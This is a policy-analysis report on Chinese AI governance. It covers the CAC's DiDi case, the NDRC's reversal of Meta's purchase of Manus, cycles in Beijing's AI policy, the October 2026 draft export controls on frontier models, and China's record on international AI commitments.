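The CAC's authority to do this was doubtful. Chinese law did not require approval for a share sale in the United States. The review rules then in force applied to purchases of products and services that might endanger cybersecurity, and DiDi's listing did not appear to involve any such purchase. On 10 July, eight days after opening the review, the CAC proposed new rules that covered foreign listings. Under the draft, companies that ran critical information infrastructure and held personal data on more than a million people would need a review before listing abroad. DigiChina notes that the CAC issued this draft alone, although the Cybersecurity Law requires it to work with other regulators.

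DiDi's review also ran past its deadline, taking more than a year. The original rules allowed 45 days, or up to three and a half months in contested cases, and the revised rules extended the maximum to five months.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about US$1.2 billion. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, one million yuan each, according to China Justice Observer's *China Imposes Administrative Penalty Against Didi for Cybersecurity*. The CAC listed 16 violations, including excessive collection of personal information. It withheld the full decision on national security grounds, and Pekingnology's *Cyberspace regulator's Q&A on DiDi's $1.2b fine* found no published calculation of the fine.

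The legal basis had changed during the case. In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision*, Mingli Shi observes that the CAC presented the case as a cybersecurity matter but decided it mainly on privacy grounds. The privacy law allows fines of up to 5 percent of annual turnover, while the cybersecurity and data security laws set much lower limits. The CAC did not explain the change. It published nothing when it apparently finished reviewing two other companies, which issued short statements saying that they had corrected unspecified problems.

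The DiDi case is strong evidence that the CAC can act first and obtain clear authority later, but weaker evidence of who gave the order. The CAC was following recent Party policy, which called for closer scrutiny of data crossing the border. The published rules on cybersecurity reviews give the Party's cyberspace commission final approval, so the Party's control over these reviews is part of the written law, but there is no public record of what the commission decided about DiDi.

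### Manus

The Manus case is more relevant to AI commitments because it involved an AI company, an American buyer and, reportedly, the Party's top security body. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources in one newspaper, the *Financial Times*.

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Central National Security Commission condemns the purchase | Soon after 29 December 2025 | Two unnamed people |
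| MOFCOM says it will assess the purchase with other departments | 8 January 2026 | Official press conference |
| Officials tell two founders not to leave China | March 2026 | Unnamed people; MOFCOM said it was not aware of this |
| NDRC announces the prohibition | 27 April 2026 | Official statement |
| Investors and managers agree to buy the company back | Reported in July 2026 | Press report on the terms |
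| Manus resumes independent operations | 1 September 2026 | Company statement |

Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a company founded in Beijing in 2022, built an early version of the AI agent Manus. In spring 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a US$75 million investment in the company. The company then moved to Singapore. A source quoted in AFP's *Caught between great powers* (2026) said the main reason was an unexpected US investigation of Benchmark under new limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Butterfly Effect laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan and blocked Chinese users. On 29 December Meta announced that it was buying the business, for a price the press put at US$2 billion or more.

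At first, it was unclear whether Beijing would step in. In early January, commerce ministry officials were checking whether Manus's move to Singapore and its sale to Meta had needed an export licence, according to UNN's *China reviews Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, which relays the *Financial Times*. One of the newspaper's sources said officials feared that other start-ups would follow Manus abroad. Another said intervention was less necessary because China did not consider the product a key technology.

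The Central National Security Commission reportedly took a much harsher view, judging Meta's purchase of Manus a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. OODA Loop's *Inside China's probe of Meta's 'conspiratorial' $2bn Manus deal* attributes this account to two people who later learned of the outcome. The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"* relies on the same *Financial Times* article, so it is not independent confirmation. The NDRC, MOFCOM and the antitrust regulator all joined the review. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest known example of a Party commission setting the course of an AI case before the ministries had decided.

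In March the NDRC summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to three people cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Chambers' *Offshore Shell Onshore Roots Jurisdiction in the Meta Manus Transaction* notes that *The Wall Street Journal* described this as guidance, not a formal exit ban. The distinction may have made little practical difference to the two men, but it means there may never have been a written order to challenge.

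The official decision came on 27 April, when the NDRC announced that the office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The announcement was one sentence long and is reproduced in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The NDRC said the office had acted "in accordance with laws and regulations", but did not name a specific law. It also gave no reasons and did not mention Meta by name, as Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes. Meta replied that the deal had complied fully with the law.

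The NDRC had a better legal basis than the CAC had against DiDi. Rules in force since January 2021 require a filing before a foreign investor takes control of a business in certain sensitive fields, including key technologies. If the investment has already gone through, the authorities can order the parties to undo it. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes a three-stage review that normally takes up to 105 business days. The prohibition came sooner than that after MOFCOM's announcement in January, so the NDRC may well have kept to its timetable, although it never published a starting date for the review.

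The weak point was jurisdiction, because the review rules cover investment inside China and, as Trivium's *Beijing Pulls a New Lever* notes, Meta had bought a company in Singapore. According to Chambers, the authorities could answer that Chinese law also covers "indirect" foreign investment, that the research had begun in Beijing, and that they had prohibited the purchase of a "project" rather than of shares in a Singapore company. This argument is plausible, but the NDRC has not said whether it relied on it. The parties could not challenge the reasoning in a Chinese court, because the Foreign Investment Law makes these decisions final.

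Even specialists had not expected this route. Many lawyers thought that Beijing would use export controls, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. Liu Xu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Bloomberg that the authorities had never before publicly announced a verdict under the investment review system, which was 15 years old. (A draft export rule of October 2026 later put the concern behind the decision into writing.)

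### Whether Meta gave Manus back

In April it was doubtful that the order could work. Bloomberg's *Xi tests China’s reach by blocking already-done Meta deal* reported that the start-up's employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, its investors had received their money, and Meta had built the start-up's code into its own services. China already blocks Facebook and Instagram, so it had little to threaten Meta with. Laila Khawaja, of the research firm Gavekal Technologies, called the decision "largely symbolic". She thought China could still control the founders' travel and perhaps force them to resign from Meta.

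The parties undid the deal. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June. Under the reported terms, the managers and most of the former investors would buy the company back at the same valuation of about US$2 billion. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* adds that the Chinese technology company Tencent would become the largest shareholder, with a minority stake, and that regulators led by the NDRC had to approve the plan.

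On 1 September Manus announced that it was operating independently again under its founders, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, so its ownership and management had changed back about four months after the order. But Meta's engineers had already worked with the code, and Chambers doubts that anyone can fully reverse the integration of data, teams and systems.

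Beijing also appears to have kept a promise. Unnamed sources told the *Financial Times* that regulators had assured Manus its business would not suffer once the separation met their demands. In September both founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that in October the company raised more than US$500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Beijing had little to lose by keeping this promise, since it had already got what it wanted.

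### Informal guidance to AI companies

Both cases involved unpublished instructions: the warning to DiDi to delay its listing and the advice to the Manus founders to stay in China. In 2026 Chinese officials gave similar instructions to AI companies that were not under investigation.

Some of these decisions concerned American investment. Bloomberg reported in late April that the NDRC and other agencies had told leading AI start-ups, including Moonshot and StepFun, to reject capital from US investors unless they had explicit approval. Regulators had decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Geopolitechs, summarising Bloomberg's report of 24 April, wrote only that China was "considering" such a restriction. Both descriptions may be accurate if officials were instructing individual companies while still working on a general policy.

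Other instructions limited foreign travel by top AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report of 26 May that Reuters carried. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) gives the reported motive as fear that Western companies would poach them.

Within months, the State Council gave officials a written basis for some travel bans. On 22 July it issued a regulation on leaving and entering China, which took effect on 15 September. Commerce officials and other authorities can stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the regulation sets no maximum length for a ban and that the authorities had issued no guidance on how to apply it.

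Officials do not have to notify the person if doing so could affect national security. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Georgetown law professor Mark Jia said that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily lose even the regulation's basic protections. The CAC said that the measures targeted illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), officials said the regulation responded to growing overseas travel and the security risks that come with it.

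As with DiDi, officials acted first and the government wrote the rule afterwards. But the new regulation does not cover everything that officials reportedly did in the spring. A DeepSeek engineer does not break an export rule by receiving a job offer from an American laboratory, so if officials tell the engineer to stay in China, they are still relying on informal guidance.

Chinese officials could carry out a promise to another government in the same way. They could tell half a dozen companies to run a particular test before release, and the companies would probably comply long before a departmental rule was ready. But the other government would have no text to read, and would find it hard to tell whether the instruction still applied a year later.

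### Whether the law restrains the Party

Chinese officials deny that any of this took place outside the law. After the Manus decision, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the government follows laws and regulations when it reviews foreign investment. MOFCOM's spokesperson, He Yadong, had already said that companies were free to operate across borders if they followed Chinese law and procedure.

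They have a reasonable case, because the CAC fined DiDi under existing laws and the investment review rules already provided for undoing a completed deal. The companies may also have had more chance to argue their side than the brief announcements suggest. According to Geopolitechs, companies often consult regulators before they file, then change or drop a deal that looks too risky. Chambers thinks the prohibition of the Manus purchase probably followed failed talks, although the published decision does not mention any.

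Other governments also claim broad powers over foreign deals. Zhou compares the Chinese system with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which likewise has wide discretion and looks past the formal structure of a deal. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell.

The comparison with the United States is weaker when it comes to published reasons and the right to appeal. When the United States forced ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Congress published its reasoning and the company took its case to the Supreme Court, where it lost in January 2025. Meta and Manus received a one-sentence decision and had no right to sue. Chinese regulators can cite a law for what they did, but nobody outside the government can make them show that the law allowed it.

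This weakness in the rule of law could help Beijing keep a promise. The Manus order undid a completed purchase worth about US$2 billion, even though the buyer was American and had little to lose in China. A Chinese AI laboratory depends on Beijing for much more, including permission to offer its chatbot to the public. If Xi had promised another government that no Chinese company would release a certain kind of model, regulators could probably stop a release within days. They would not have to wait for the National People's Congress or worry about a lawsuit.

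The same power makes a promise less durable, because leaders can privately remove restraints as well as impose them. Even writing the promise into a law or a State Council regulation would not prevent officials from quietly stopping enforcement.

The DiDi and Manus cases are also limited as evidence about AI safety, because in both Beijing was trying to stop data, technology or talent from ending up under American influence. Neither company had built a model that officials considered too dangerous to release. The leadership may be less willing to act as forcefully against a national champion whose model is about to overtake an American one.

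Better evidence would come from a case in which the law constrained the leadership. If a court accepted a lawsuit against the central CAC, or the investment review office cleared a purchase that the Central National Security Commission had opposed, that would suggest that the law restrains Party bodies as well as companies. A published decision with reasons, followed by the same reasoning in the next case, would be weaker evidence, as would a record of the CAC meeting its own deadlines in later reviews of foreign listings.

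A leaked or published instruction to a regulator to ignore a rule still in force would support the opposite view. For China's promises to other states, the most useful evidence would be a case in which Beijing privately ordered a leading AI company to hold back a profitable model to keep such a promise.

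## When and why Beijing changes the direction of AI policy

Beijing has changed course on AI every two to three years since 2017. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the changes to the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. Leaders treat technology as a source of growth and give companies more freedom when they think China is behind, then reassert control when they think it is strong. The clearest recent change came on 16 October 2026, when two ministries proposed export licences for the most advanced Chinese models.

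### Four periods since 2017

| Period | Policy | View of Chinese technology | Economy | Main agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Promotion, few rules | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | MOST |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Control | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | CAC |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Relaxation | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | CAC and NDRC |
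| From early 2025 | Undecided | Close to the best, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Not yet clear |

The first period began with the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Provinces used subsidies and research parks to compete for companies, and the government directed its existing venture capital funds toward AI. Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The CAC played only a marginal role.

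By 2020 Chinese companies led the world market in facial recognition, and many in the Party believed China had largely caught up in AI. Regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba US$2.8 billion and eliminated most of the private tutoring industry. The CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes during the same period.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, a month after Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips. China's economy was also in trouble. Property investment fell by 10 percent, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. The CAC softened its generative AI rules that summer, and plans for a comprehensive AI law were delayed.

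DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence in early 2025, but the economy did not recover with it. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and growth had moved together until then.

Their own figures don't fit that claim well. From 2017 to 2020, growth was steady but leaders thought China was behind technologically. The two indicators implied different policies, and the policy Beijing chose matched the technological one. The crackdown began in 2020, the weakest year for growth in the table. Growth rebounded to 8.4 percent afterwards, which may have helped prolong the crackdown. Leaders' confidence in China's technology therefore explains policy in all three completed periods better than growth does. However, three periods are few, and analysts judged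 that confidence partly from the policies it is supposed to explain.

### What the pattern gets right about 2026

Chinese technology gained more ground in 2026. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Vals AI ranked second in the world, according to Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026). Investment also returned to at least one part of the industry. Robotics and other "embodied" AI raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to CAICT figures reported by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. CAICT thought the sector was overheating.

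On Singer and Sheehan's account, this should have brought more control. It did, but mostly over cross-border activity: American investment, travel by top AI staff and, with the October proposal, exports of AI technology. At home, the CAC was easing its draft rules on companion chatbots for most developers, and three agencies were promoting AI agents.

Singer and Sheehan noticed early signs of this in 2025. Authorities in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening DeepSeek's would-be investors and had told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees had handed in their passports. In the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, Beijing worried about what algorithms and rich technology companies were doing inside China. In 2026 it seemed more worried about losing assets it had come to value. The theory of confidence and growth predicts reasonably well how much control Beijing wants, but not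 what it wants to control.

The 2022 change of direction is the most useful for judging Beijing's promises to other states, because a single foreign product triggered it. If Beijing agreed to hold back Chinese models while it felt secure, another American breakthrough could quickly make the agreement look like a mistake.

### Zhang's account of laxity and crackdown

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, attributes the swings to how the Chinese bureaucracy works. In *High Wire: How China Regulates Big Tech and Governs Its Economy* (2024), Zhang calls this explanation the "dynamic pyramid model". Power is concentrated at the top, but the leaders have limited time and depend on the agencies below for information. While the leaders favour growth, an agency gains little by disciplining successful companies, so problems accumulate. Once the leaders show alarm,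 agencies compete to show their zeal and do more damage than anyone intended. Investors panic, growth suffers, and the leaders signal the agencies to ease off.

The model fits the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 well and explains why regulators go too far, which confidence and growth cannot explain. It also fits the spring of 2026, when several agencies acted on investment and travel within months of the Central National Security Commission's reported verdict on the Manus sale.

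In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang applies the argument to AI, claiming that China's AI rules are more lenient than they look and mainly signal the state's support for the industry. Zhang warns that this leniency could let dangers build up until an accident happens. Singer and Sheehan would expect strict rules on frontier models when Beijing feels ahead, while Zhang's model suggests that such rules would come suddenly after a disaster and be too broad. If Zhang is right, China could easily keep a safety commitment made in the lenient phase because it would require little, but might abandon one made after an accident once the alarm faded.

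The ministries worked on the October 2026 export proposal for months, consulted companies and included many exceptions, so it does not look like one of the overreactions Zhang describes.

### Announcement 48

Announcement 48, issued by the commerce and science ministries (MOFCOM and MOST), would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives the split for AI, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) itemises the biomedicine entries. The remaining entries cover solar power.

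| Field | Banned | Licence needed | Total | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | 17 | 23 | Large models, agents, chip design, computing clusters, information processing |
| Solar power | 5 | 7 | 12 | Making polysilicon, wafers and cells |
| Biomedicine | 3 | 2 | 5 | Altering pathogens, cell and gene therapy, small RNA drugs |
| All | 14 | 26 | 40 | |

The AI bans cover the following:

- AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
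- large models offered as services after training on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law
- high-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- highly accurate systems for checking whether data crossing China's border contain deepfakes

Companies would need licences to export advanced agents, designs for AI chips and memory chips, technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and AI that finds software vulnerabilities. The restricted list also includes deepfake detectors, voice recognition, and translation systems for Chinese and minority languages.

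Colville reports that the thresholds for the ban on exporting offensive hacking tools include success at escaping sandboxes and at self-replication. No binding AI rule seems to require tests for these abilities, but if the ban survives, companies with foreign customers will have a reason to measure them. The ban would cover only exports, so a company could still use the same system inside China.

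### The three tests for a frontier model

An exporter would need a licence for the core technology of any model that meets one of these tests:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else.

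Core technology includes a model's weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture design, and methods for faster training or use. A company can therefore fall under the rule without handing over a complete model.

ChinaTalk (2026) notes that the first threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in a California law. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this threshold by 20 October. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 had passed 2 trillion parameters.

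The ranking test is the broadest and the least certain. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often differ. A cheap, popular model could qualify just by being widely used. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, was first in the usage table on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Colville points out that the official news agency Xinhua and *People's Daily* cite that table.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, combines this entry with the size test, implying that a large model needs a licence only if it was trained on such data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the two as separate. The important-data entry does not apply if such data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training material and the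 company meets some further conditions, but the model may still need a licence because of its size.

### Which tests catch Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot's Kimi blog, or 2.78 trillion by the more exact count in 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. It is a "mixture of experts" model, so only about 104 billion parameters are active for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes.

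| Test | Kimi K3 | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Not disclosed; probably well below | Probably not |
| 2 trillion parameters | 2.78 trillion | Yes |
| World top ten | Second overall at Vals AI in July | Yes in July; depends on the date of export |

Moonshot has not published how much text it trained on or how many hours its chips ran, so outsiders have to estimate the computing. A common rule of thumb multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens:

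operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would have had to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the level of the largest Chinese models, it would have trained on about 32 trillion. These figures come from a rule of thumb that leaves out later training by trial and error, but Epoch AI's estimates also put every Chinese model well below 10^26 operations.

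The parameter test matters so much in China because Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, and a mixture-of-experts design lets them build a very large model without running all of it at every step. A threshold borrowed from American law would have missed their best models. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could deliberately keep a model just under 2 trillion parameters, although the ranking test might still cover it.

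Even so, Moonshot would not need a licence for the Kimi K3 weights, because it published them on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*) and the draft excludes AI technology that is already public. It would need one for private technology behind the model, such as an unreleased intermediate version, and for the weights of a successor of the same size.

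The tests are a poor measure of danger because size, computing power and rank are only rough signs of general ability. Kimi K3 would be on the list even if it refused every harmful request. A much smaller model that was unusually good at breaking into computers would not meet these tests unless it also ranked highly, so it might be covered only by the separate entries on hacking.

### Four ways to take a model abroad

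The rules for a restricted model also depend on how it crosses the border. MOFCOM explained the differences in a Q&A, which the Chinese news site IT Home reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign users reach the model through an app, a website or their own software, or puts a lightweight version on their devices | Outside the controls |
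| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Hands the weights to one foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |

The first line protects much of the industry's income. Chinese companies told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) that text chatbots earn little at home and that foreign demand has become their main source of growth. A company that wants to avoid licences can keep its model's weights in China and sell access to the model, as the leading American laboratories sell access to theirs. The rules give Chinese companies a small incentive to close their models, even though MOFCOM says it wants to encourage open ones.

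Automatic licences are meant to offset that incentive. MOFCOM says that, in essence, a company can export as soon as it has reported. But China has no established procedure for automatic licences for technology exports. For imported goods, they usually take ten working days, according to Colville. MOFCOM has also not offered automatic licences for banned technologies, so a company could not use one to publish a hacking system that met the thresholds for a ban.

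Officials could stop an open model only before its weights are published. After that, the controls no longer cover the weights, and officials cannot recall them.

### Registration, comments and the missing final text

Since 16 October, exports of the 40 technologies have had to be registered in advance, and this requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that were already under way. It applies when the technology is sold to a foreign owner or licensed to someone abroad, when its Chinese owner comes under foreign control, and in any other case MOFCOM specifies.

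Companies decide for themselves whether a planned export is on the list. ChinaTalk noticed that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. Registration does not require permission, but MOFCOM learns from it who is sending what to whom before settling the final rules.

The duty did not stop open releases in its first week. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reports, citing a social media account of the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The broadcaster had a strong incentive to show the system working smoothly, and two well-known companies are a small sample.

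The public could comment from 16 October to 15 November on the list of technologies, the thresholds, the controls and the exceptions, according to IT Home's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Officials had already consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies, according to the state broadcaster, which dated the start of the work to the first half of 2026. Two lawyers it quoted compared the public draft with one from a few months earlier and found that officials had adjusted the AI thresholds and accepted several of the companies' requests.

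No final text seems to have appeared by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, although the law firm may have written it earlier. The previous revision of the catalogue took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to a final list in July. At that pace, the AI entries would be final around April 2027. ChinaTalk expects companies to rush to release large models before then, because models that are already public will be exempt.

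### Has Xi turned against open models?

In his July speech at the World AI Conference, Xi praised open source and called AI a public good. Three months later, his ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence to publish their best models.

Some evidence does suggest a reversal. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that officials were considering export controls on advanced models and had met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable ones. According to Graylin, who attended the conference for Asia Society, laboratory leaders reported no pressure to close their models, but Graylin thought their confidence might be misplaced. The parameter test will also apply to more models each year as models grow. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Colville thinks the licences weaken the principle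 that researchers may publish their work without permission.

However, if the state broadcaster's account is right, officials were already drafting the controls when Xi spoke, which is evidence against a reversal. His speech also paired openness with keeping AI safe and controllable. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and wrote part of the Asia Society report, predicted after the speech that Beijing would prohibit clear misuse, keep encouraging experiments and see little reason for a blanket ban on open models. The October draft came close to her prediction. It would ban hacking tools and grant automatic licences to most open releases. Graylin had suggested that the planned restriction might be narrower than a general move to closed weights, and so far it is.

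Beijing also has practical reasons to keep models open. Singer and Sheehan point out that no province could afford to train its own frontier model, but any province can adapt a free one. Foreign developers who build on Chinese models give China influence that it could not easily buy. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, intends to keep publishing its weights, according to Graylin.

Others see the controls as a bargaining tool. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, argues that China used to fear being cut off by others but now has leverage of its own, because Washington controls chips and Beijing can control what people build with them. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* calls the revision routine but complains at length about American investment rules that push Chinese start-ups to move abroad. MOFCOM denies that the measures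 are aimed at any country.

The catalogue's history supports the bargaining view. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Beijing added battery technologies in July 2025, which showed its confidence that China led the world in them, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Under a separate export regime, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its controls on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The short extension suggests that Beijing expects to use these controls in bargaining.

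China has continued to introduce new controls since October. From 29 December, companies will need licences to export certain robots and the software that runs them, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026).

As written, the draft refines the policy of openness, because almost every open release has a quick route to approval. It also gives MOFCOM new leverage. In April 2025 the ministry disrupted the world's supply of rare earths largely by processing ordinary licences slowly, and it could delay an automatic licence for a leading open model in the same way. The first release it holds up, and the reason it gives, will show whether refining openness or gaining leverage matters more.

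The licences could also help Beijing keep a promise about dangerous models. If Xi agreed with another government that no Chinese company would publish the weights of a model with certain hacking or biological abilities, officials could enforce the agreement by refusing a licence. But MOFCOM and MOST say they will keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops, and will remove what is no longer advanced. A safeguard that depended on the catalogue could therefore disappear in a routine update if Chinese officials decided that the ability was no longer advanced.

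## China's multilateral and company commitments on AI, and what followed

Since 2023, China and its companies have made about a dozen promises on AI to other states or to the public, but only four were specific enough for anyone to check whether they were kept. In three, the Chinese government promised to found an international organisation, to pay dues to it, and to give developing countries training and technology. The fourth came from Zhipu, a Beijing company now known abroad as Z.ai. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it promised to publish a plan for managing severe risks, but it missed the deadline. Zhipu's promise was the only one of the four that would have restrained a Chinese laboratory.

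### Summit declarations and the United Nations

| Text | Date | China's position | Legal force | Specific duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Author | None | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Endorsed | Political only | None beyond further meetings |
| UN resolutions on safe AI and on capacity building | March and July 2024 | Co-sponsored the first, proposed the second | Recommendations | None |
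| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Did not endorse | Political only | Work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Endorsed | Political only | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Author | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Political only | None |

At Bletchley Park, the governments agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. They resolved to identify the risks they shared, study them together and write their own policies, which could differ by country. A government could meet these commitments by attending the next meeting and adopting some rules on AI.

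China's later conduct is consistent with the declaration. Its 2024 safety framework listed loss of human control as a risk, and CnAISDA, China's association of safety institutions, gave foreign institutes a Chinese partner. But the declaration required neither step, and China had its own reasons for both, so they are weak evidence of whether it keeps its promises.

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks this order is typical of Chinese officials, who often start a domestic project in the Party's own vocabulary, giving the idea Chinese roots, and then move towards the foreign version. If Singer is right, a new Chinese text on a subject is an early sign that Beijing may accept an international agreement on it.

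China was more cautious about more specific texts. In May 2024, ministers at the Seoul summit agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, but China did not join them. It signed the Paris statement, which dealt mainly with access to AI, openness, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives.

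The UN texts require even less of a frontier laboratory. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sees no prospect that the current UN initiatives will lead to binding rules. The Assembly has also created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 over strong American objections. China voted in favour, consistent with its stated position that the UN is the main channel for governing AI. The vote placed little burden on China, since the panel assesses research and cannot inspect a laboratory.

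It is hardest to hold China to the texts it wrote itself. The Initiative calls for respecting national sovereignty and developing AI as a global public good, and it opposes using technological monopolies or coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. In July 2026 Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

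Chinese agencies have taken actions that are hard to reconcile with these principles. In April 2026 the NDRC undid Meta's purchase of Manus without giving reasons, and in October two ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of leading Chinese models. But Beijing has never defined how broadly a government may interpret national security, so nobody can show that it broke its commitments. It can also point out that the controls in the October draft would not cover foreign users' access to Chinese models.

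### Military AI

Governments used to discuss military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2023 they have also discussed AI that helps with targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, according to Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. A series of conferences on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, has produced three texts, none of them binding, and the United States has promoted a fourth.

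| Text | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration on military AI | 2023 | Did not endorse | Author |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| REAIM text, A Coruña in Spain | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China accepted the most general of the four texts. The Seoul blueprint included a clause on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China probably did not refuse the blueprint over that principle, because Xi affirmed it with Biden two months later. Beijing may have objected to other clauses, or preferred to give the assurance directly to Washington.

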